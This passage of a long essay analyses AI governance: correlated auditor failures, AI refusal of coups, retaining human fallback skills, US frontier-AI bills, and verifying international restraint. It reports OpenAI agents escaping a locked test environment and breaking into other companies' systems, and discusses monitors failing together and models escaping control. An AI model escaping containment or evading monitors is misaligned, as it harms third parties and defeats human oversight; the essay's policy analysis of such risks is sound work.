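Relying on one reviewer creates a single point of failure, so a country could instead have separate bodies build powerful AI, give it orders, audit it and stop it. A company would build the system and an elected government might command it, but neither could choose the auditors. A court or regulator could cut off the system's computing power without the consent of either. Anyone who wanted to misuse the system would then have to win over or deceive several institutions. Congress did something similar with nuclear power in the 1970s, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency had been both promoting and regulating reactors.

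Several checks can be much safer than one if they fail independently. For example, if three auditors each miss a dangerous fault 10 percent of the time, all three would miss it once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw that makes all three auditors miss the fault, perhaps because they all use the same AI model to read the evidence. The chance that they all miss it is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, which is 51 times the 0.1 percent chance without the shared flaw. Adding a fourth auditor with the same flaw, or halving each auditor's own error rate, would still leave the chance at about 5 percent. Reducing the chance of the shared flaw to 1 percent would lower it to about 1.1 percent. A government should therefore spend most of its audit budget on making the auditors different from each other.

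Real checks do share flaws. Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers separately write software to the same specification and ran each version on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different programmers mishandled the same difficult inputs. AI models seem to have the same problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Buying from several suppliers protects a government against one supplier's bankruptcy or blackmail, but less against a mistake common to the whole industry. Barak's plan to have AI monitor AI depends heavily on how different the monitors are.

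People can also share a flaw by relying on each other. Each person who approved the tumbler campaign in South Korea may have assumed that somebody else had opened the attachment.

Who pays the auditors also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a randomised experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as meeting the pollution standard when it didn't, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing an AI system is much harder than measuring smoke, so an auditor who wanted to please a client would find it easier to do so.

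### AI that refuses to help seize power

Soldiers and officials have often stopped a coup by refusing to take part, and obedient AI would remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues similarly propose that AI agents, especially those working for governments, refuse illegal orders, as a human official should.

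Anthropic's constitution, a document the company published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, has a firm rule against Claude helping any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. The rule also applies to requests from Anthropic. The constitution compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation such seizures have needed in the past. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether people are gaining power fairly, whether anyone can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

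The constitution also generally ranks human oversight above Claude's other ethical aims for now, because Anthropic may have given a model bad values without realising it. Claude may refuse a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to stop people from correcting it or shutting it down.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. Since a reorganisation in October 2026, the document's foundation has been faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Human agency is another of its five main values. A 2025 version stated that humanity should control how AI is used, ruled out using the models to erode participation in civic life, and told them not to adopt survival or gathering resources as goals of their own.

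The two companies agree that a model shouldn't resist human correction. Anthropic discusses power grabs in more detail and names itself as a possible culprit, while OpenAI puts more weight on following instructions within fixed limits. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which isn't evidence of what a model would do during a real coup.

Critics can fairly object that a rule like this gives a veto to the AI, or to the company that trained it. Suppose two people claim to have won a presidential election and each orders the army's AI to arrest the other. If the AI decides which order is lawful, it takes a side, using guidance written by a few employees of a private company. An elected government might reasonably object to unelected employees having that influence.

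Refusing is still a much smaller power than ruling, because an AI that declines an order can't put its own policy in place, and people can do the job themselves or use another system. Refusal amounts to a veto only when people have no alternative. When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

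But the same alternatives would help plotters. Suppose a government can turn to three suppliers whose systems each refuse a lawful order by mistake 10 percent of the time and refuse an unlawful one 90 percent of the time, independently of each other. All three would refuse a lawful order 0.1 percent of the time, but at least one would help with an unlawful order 27 percent of the time. Having more suppliers weakens both the companies' power to block lawful orders and the protection against unlawful ones, unless the law requires all of them to refuse the same orders. A legislature could write that rule in public, which would also answer much of the complaint about private companies.

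A model's refusal is weakest as a safeguard against the company that trains it, because the company can retrain the model to comply. For the safeguard to work against the company, someone outside it would need to inspect the model's training.

### Keeping the ability to go back

Reviewers, auditors and refusals can all fail, so people also need to be able to take a decision back from a machine, which our bank could no longer do.

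Aviation has long experience of this problem. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This is a worrying result for people who supervise AI, because most of their work is thinking.

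In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew didn't understand what the aircraft was doing, and within about four and a half minutes it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude. Airlines can provide this training cheaply in a simulator, and regulators require pilots to pass regular tests. Aviation shows that an industry can rely heavily on automation while paying to keep people competent, but few other industries have such regulators or accidents that are as hard to ignore.

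Doctors may lose skill faster than the bank's officers did. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

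People can sometimes recover a lost skill. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam GPS. The Academy could do this because enough people still knew how to navigate that way.

Suppose our bank needs 60 officers to lend without its AI, and each officer can train four more in a year. If it has kept 12 officers, it will have 60 after one year. If it has kept only one, it will have 5 after one year and 25 after two, and will reach 60 during the third. If it has kept none, it will have to find a teacher elsewhere. Paying 12 people to do work that a machine does better looks wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong, so a bank facing competition probably won't do it unless a regulator makes all its rivals do the same.

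Organisations also have to practise stopping their automated systems. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital began sending millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse. They had the authority and the means to stop trading, but no rehearsed procedure for doing it. A bank could turn off its lending system for one quiet week a year to find out which tasks its staff have forgotten how to do.

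An expiry date can make going back the default. If an AI system's authority lapses every two years, its supporters have to make the case for renewing it. This safeguard failed under Germany's Enabling Act because the ruler controlled those who decided on renewal, but it can also fail in a democracy if renewal becomes routine. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 needs renewing every year, and every president since has renewed it. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. A good renewal rule for AI would require both a signature and evidence, such as a recent test in which people did the job unaided. Utah could try such a rule because its agreements for its prescribing pilots are temporary.

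### Who could stop a dangerous model, and on what proof

All these safeguards are part of the American debate over regulating the most advanced AI. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that models which fail high safety standards should have their release "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October would have made blocking or reversing releases difficult. Amodei's stronger plan, published on 30 November as *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to hold back dangerous models.

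The table compares the November plan with the leaked draft, as Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* and Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's plan, November |
|---|---|---|
| What the government could block | A model's release or use | Release, use inside the company, and training |
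| Who would decide | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The government, by a defined administrative process |
| What it would have to show | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | An "unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who would test models | Evaluators who register with the government but certify themselves | Government agencies or evaluators that they license |
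| State safety laws | Federal law would override some | States could mostly go further |

Under the leaked draft, the government would have to prove that a model was dangerous. The word "imminent" could matter more than the casualty figure. A court might decline to block a model with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, an average of 10,000 deaths, because the harm wasn't imminent, yet block one that was almost certain to injure 51 people next week. The court also wouldn't have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the court would have to weigh the harm a block did to the company, its users and the public, but not the harm of *not* blocking. He thought the draft would probably make an order blocking a model harder to get than it is now.

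A court does protect against a different danger, that a president who could halt any model at will could threaten a company until it supplied a system loyal to the White House. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive had already targeted. One way to guard against both dangers would be to let an agency impose a short emergency stop at once and require a court to confirm it within weeks.

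The rules on evaluators drew just as much criticism. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, which is roughly what happened in Gujarat. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Anthropic's own June framework had proposed evaluators with no financial ties to the company, and a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators.

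Licensing also has drawbacks. *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026) reports that Avijit Ghosh, one of the three who warned about human oversight of agents, told a Harvard panel that letting only a fixed list of organisations evaluate models would lose useful discoveries by everyone else. The approved evaluators might also all miss the same problems. A law could avoid this by licensing compulsory testers while still making companies respond to bug reports from the public.

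Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that congressional offices had asked for the June framework in legislative language, and that the resulting draft left out some of what the company wanted. He promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

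The November plan addresses several of these complaints. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points. The plan would also block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, which shifts some of the burden of proof to the company. But nobody yet has a reliable way to measure whether safety has kept up, so Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputed judgment calls. Lifland would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products, but would prefer a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which is easier to check.

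The most novel proposal is the speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones, so people would have time to find a flaw before it could be passed on. If evaluators had a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden flaw in each week of looking, their chance of finding it would be 19 percent in the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, 60 percent in 60 days and 74 percent in 90 days.

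Critics mostly judge the speed limit by how much it would slow AI down. Lifland's model predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

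Parekh reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to safety work and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. The company loses something by taking these steps, but it calls them experiments and can end them whenever it likes, so they do not bind it. Karpf had already asked in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), why the company winning the race should help decide its speed.

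A law could bind both Anthropic and its American rivals, as the fine did in the two-firm game, but it would be hard to pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation, and welcomes this as a chance to avoid heavy-handed rules. Even a strong American law would stop only American companies. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need China's agreement.

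## Whether rivals can verify each other's restraint

An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down would be of little use to either government if neither could tell whether the other was keeping it. American companies would have the same problem with an agreement among themselves. Both agreements would need verification, which means checking that each party keeps to the agreed limit without taking its word for it.

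### When cheating pays

In the two-firm game, a firm gains 4 by dropping human sign-off while its rival keeps it. If both firms have promised to keep it, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*d* × *P* > 4,

where *d* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat and *P* is the penalty. With a penalty of 10, they must catch cheats more than 40 percent of the time.

Inspectors also sometimes punish honest firms by mistake, which raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If they catch 45 percent of cheats but wrongly punish 10 percent of honest firms, a cheat expects to lose 4.5 and an honest firm 1. Cheating then adds only 3.5 to a firm's expected loss, which is less than the firm gains by cheating, even though detection is above 40 percent.

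The gain from cheating matters more than either number. A government that expects the first country with superintelligence to gain a lasting advantage might value cheating at 100 instead of 4. A penalty of 10 couldn't deter it even if detection were certain, and at 90 percent detection the penalty would have to exceed 111. No court can fine the United States or China that much, but their rivals could impose sanctions or drop their own restraint. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that states might also sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. Catching a cheat early helps too, because a country gains much less from two weeks of cheating than from two years.

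Rivals can fail to maintain restraint even if neither wants to cheat. Suppose a firm earns 10 if both firms keep sign-off but only 8 if it drops sign-off while its rival keeps it. Each firm would then rather keep sign-off as long as the other does. A firm that keeps it alone still earns 4, and if both drop it, each still earns 7. With these payoffs, a firm does better by keeping sign-off only if its rival is more than 60 percent likely to keep it too. Two honest firms could therefore abandon an agreement that both wanted because neither could prove its honesty, so both would benefit from being inspected.

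### Chips, data centres and training runs

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Companies train the largest models on many thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment, so a government can already find most of the biggest data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, but nobody has a complete register of who owns the chips.

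With a register of chips, inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If a company had moved 1 percent of its chips to a secret site, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But sampling wouldn't reveal chips that were never registered. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips.

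A 2025 draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cap training at 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap. A smuggled batch of 5,000, worth very roughly $160 million, would need six days.

Satellite photographs and electricity bills don't show what the chips are calculating. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies would declare their training runs and keep records of them. Inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the calculation to check whether the declared run produces those weights. No government requires this yet.

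Even a good treaty limiting training would have gaps. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from those that score well, so much of the computing looks like serving customers. Companies also keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after four years, training under a fixed cap could achieve what would have taken 64 times as much computing power when the treaty began.

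### Inspectors inside companies

Inspectors working inside a company could learn things that satellites can't detect, such as whether people still choose the experiments or only sign off on an AI's choices. They could interview staff and compare the answers with the company's logs. One domestic model is America's nuclear regulator, which stations its own inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. At AI companies, outside testers mostly work by invitation, and no treaty gives foreign inspectors access.

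Companies have a good reason to keep foreign inspectors out. A model's weights fit on a few portable drives, so an inspector with enough access to check a model properly might also be able to steal it. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory say governments would have to agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share for inspection, and how to protect them.

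Inspectors with full access would still have trouble judging whether a model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz note that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas no method of examining a model's internal workings yet gives evidence that all AI experts would accept. Inspectors would also miss a project in a building they didn't inspect. At present a worried employee might report it, but if AI did most of a company's research, fewer employees would need to know about the project.

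### Human command of weapons

A requirement that humans control weapons is probably the hardest of these limits to verify. A drone that waits for a person to approve each shot can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. For now, armies can publish their rules, invite foreign observers to exercises and set up hotlines. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, because they reduce risk through openness without limiting any weapon.

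More ambitious governments could require tamper-proof logs of every human approval. But a log would show only that somebody pressed a button, and they may have done so hastily, as officers using Israel's Lavender system reportedly did. Fujimoto and Benz also want governments to monitor the computing power that armies use for AI. They suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in general ones, and they want researchers to test this.

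In June 2026, Fujimoto and Benz suggested that each state should perhaps insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their military systems. A state at risk of attack hardly trusts the enemy's generals, but Fujimoto and Benz think a fully autonomous system is worse because it might pursue a military objective without any human compassion.

One reason is that people sometimes refuse. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and correctly called it a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An adversary's human officers are also easier to deal with after an accident. If a commander fires by mistake, the two governments can talk, examine the evidence and agree on what happened, but if an AI system does, its owners may be unable to explain why or to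 promise convincingly that it won't happen again.

Another officer in Petrov's place might have believed the computer. A government that considered the enemy's leaders reckless might even prefer a predictable machine, if one existed. But the suggestion has a practical attraction that Fujimoto and Benz say little about, because a human in command usually makes an army slower. Hawks could support the demand because they would like a slower enemy, and doves because they would like a more cautious one. However, each army would want to stay fast while its enemy slowed down, which is the same problem as in the two-firm game.

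Nuclear weapons look like the best place to start, because a country with submarines that can survive an attack doesn't have to respond to one within minutes. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to just switching the system on.

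### Missiles and microbes

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, with each side's inspectors watching the other. Soviet inspectors permanently monitored the gate of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, and Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk.

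The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked like it from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors could then check compliance without opening the missile or making the Soviets reveal the design of their warheads. Inspectors of AI systems would need a similar way to check a model without copying it.

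The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the truth came out only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

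Fujimoto and Benz give three reasons why governments have never agreed on inspections for biology: private companies do much of the work, researchers all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three apply to AI, and software is even easier to hide than microbes. Data centres are more like missiles because they are large, expensive and hard to move. An agreement that limited data centres might therefore work roughly as the INF Treaty did, while one that limited algorithms or finished models would probably lack inspections, like the biological convention.

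In some ways, the comparison with missiles makes limits on AI look easier to verify than they are. Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies own most of the chips. Missiles took years to develop, but AI changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finished it. Inspectors could also confirm that a missile was gone by watching its destruction, while a company can keep a copy of a model it claims to have deleted.

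The INF Treaty also shows that detection isn't enough. In 2014, 13 years after the treaty's inspections ended, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty after five years of pressure changed nothing. In the formula, *d* was high enough but *P* was too low. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so this is a poor time to rely on the habit of arms control.

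### What companies and governments have agreed so far

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wanted the means to slow down more than an immediate slowdown. They wrote that the world may need "the option to buy time", that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone at once don't exist. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

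So many senior people signed the letter that it would be hard for any of these companies to call the idea absurd. But signing was easy, because it committed no company to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly to show everyone that others saw the need for coordination. He said he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

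Britain wants to write the principles, and on 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

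Only the independent checks come close to verification, and the announcement doesn't mention one country inspecting another. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Krasodomski (2026) says in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Without them, the compact would mostly bind countries that aren't building the most powerful systems.

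China's position leaves it many options. Two days after Amodei published his September call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo was milder the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and named the United Nations as the main channel for global talks.

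Guo neither accepted nor refused a slowdown, and he didn't mention inspections. His statements about control are close to Burnham's, so the two governments could probably sign the same statement of principles, but China might still not let anyone count its chips.

The two largest AI powers, the US and China, have at least agreed to talk. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported in September that they would create a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides were due to meet by November. The channel wouldn't detect cheating, but it could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack.

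### Whether to stop alone

A company or country that can't verify its rivals' restraint could still stop first and see whether they follow. Scott Alexander argued against this in his essay *Against SURA*. He uses SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") to mean the view that companies, employees and countries that understand the danger must stop regardless of what their rivals do, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

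Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises Alexander's argument before criticising it. Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen, so he argues that people should also prepare for Plan C, in which the race continues. As Vitalik Buterin describes Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously build up a lead, pause among themselves when AI is about to become really dangerous, and use that time to make one system safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up. If those companies stop now, or their most careful researchers quit, they won't have the lead this plan requires.

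Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had argued against a weak version of the opposing view. Irving defends a conditional pause, in which a leading company stops its research on making models more capable, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The company invites others to join and resumes training if they don't.

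In the two-firm game, restoring sign-off is a much better bet for a firm that can drop it again if its rival doesn't follow. When both firms have dropped sign-off, each earns 7 a round. A firm that restores it alone earns 4, which is 3 less. If the rival then follows, each earns 10, which is 3 more than before in every later round. For a firm that values each round at 90 percent of the one before, those later gains are worth 27 today. A one-round trial is therefore worthwhile if the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to follow. If the firm had to restore sign-off for good, whatever its rival did, that chance would need to be above about 56 percent.

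Alexander thinks that persuading companies to make conditional promises ("we will stop if you do") should be easier than persuading them to stop outright. Irving disagrees because a company that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do. A rival could, for example, announce a pause but keep using its most capable model for research without releasing it. Under Irving's plan, a company can stop without evidence about its rivals, but it needs some to decide whether others have joined before it resumes.

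A short pause is possible. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. According to Axios, Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. But OpenAI was dealing with its own emergency, so the episode doesn't show whether rivals would join a pause.

Lifland makes a similar case for countries. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research but proceed as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

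Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it is in practice the same as openly trying to dominate, since in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and race to get powerful AI before the bad guys do. He cites Alexander's own older idea that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are in the right. Argument is such a method, at least in good conditions, but in a race the fastest side wins whether or not it is right.

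His objection is also practical, because rivals can't inspect a company's intentions. A company that races in order to be careful later looks the same to them as one that races to win. Plan C therefore gives them a reason to speed up, which shortens the lead the plan depends on.

Alexander answered that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He says in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) that when bargaining fails, the next step shouldn't be to press the better side to surrender. He hates war, for example, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government and a second militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government found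 out, it would presumably arrest both groups.

The two comparisons differ in whether the better side's own project is a danger. Ukraine's army wouldn't kill everyone if it won, but a careful company's superintelligence might. Someone therefore has reason to side with Alexander if they think careful companies would probably succeed, and with Pace if they think those companies would probably fail. Irving's proposal is attractive under either belief, because it risks only part of a lead. The charge in Alexander's definition doesn't apply to it either, since it includes a plan for what happens if the race continues. Mowshowitz, who supports calls to stop, accepts that a global pause may well not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point.

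### Whether enforcement would concentrate power

An authority that could find every large group of chips and switch it off would be extremely powerful. It could shut down a critic's data centre on a pretext, or exempt its own data centres. If a government enforced the limits at home while its intelligence agencies ignored them, it would gain exclusive access to the best AI, one of the three risk factors for a coup that Davidson and colleagues identify. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could also deny advanced AI to all other countries, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises five nuclear powers and bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

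Governments can reduce this danger by separating inspection from punishment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit nuclear sites and report what they find, but they have no army and can't fine anybody. The agency's board of 35 countries decides whether to refer a case to the UN Security Council. This separation makes the inspectors' power hard to abuse, but it also weakens enforcement, because the United States, China and three other countries can each veto action by the Council. The INF Treaty had no central authority. Each side inspected the other, and either could leave if it found cheating. This arrangement suits two powers of similar strength, but it gives smaller countries no say.

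Limiting what inspectors look for would also help. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that general controls on computing power could harm privacy and shift power, and suggest restricting the controls to military AI. That would protect ordinary companies, but it would leave out the commercial laboratories where the most capable systems are now built.

The fewer chips it takes to do something dangerous, the more intrusive enforcement has to be. As long as the chips needed fill a building the size of a warehouse, inspectors can leave nearly everyone alone. If 100,000 chips are needed today and the number halves every eight months, about 1,600 will be enough in four years and about 25 in eight. Inspectors would then have to search university basements and ordinary offices, which would give people who fear the enforcers a much better case.
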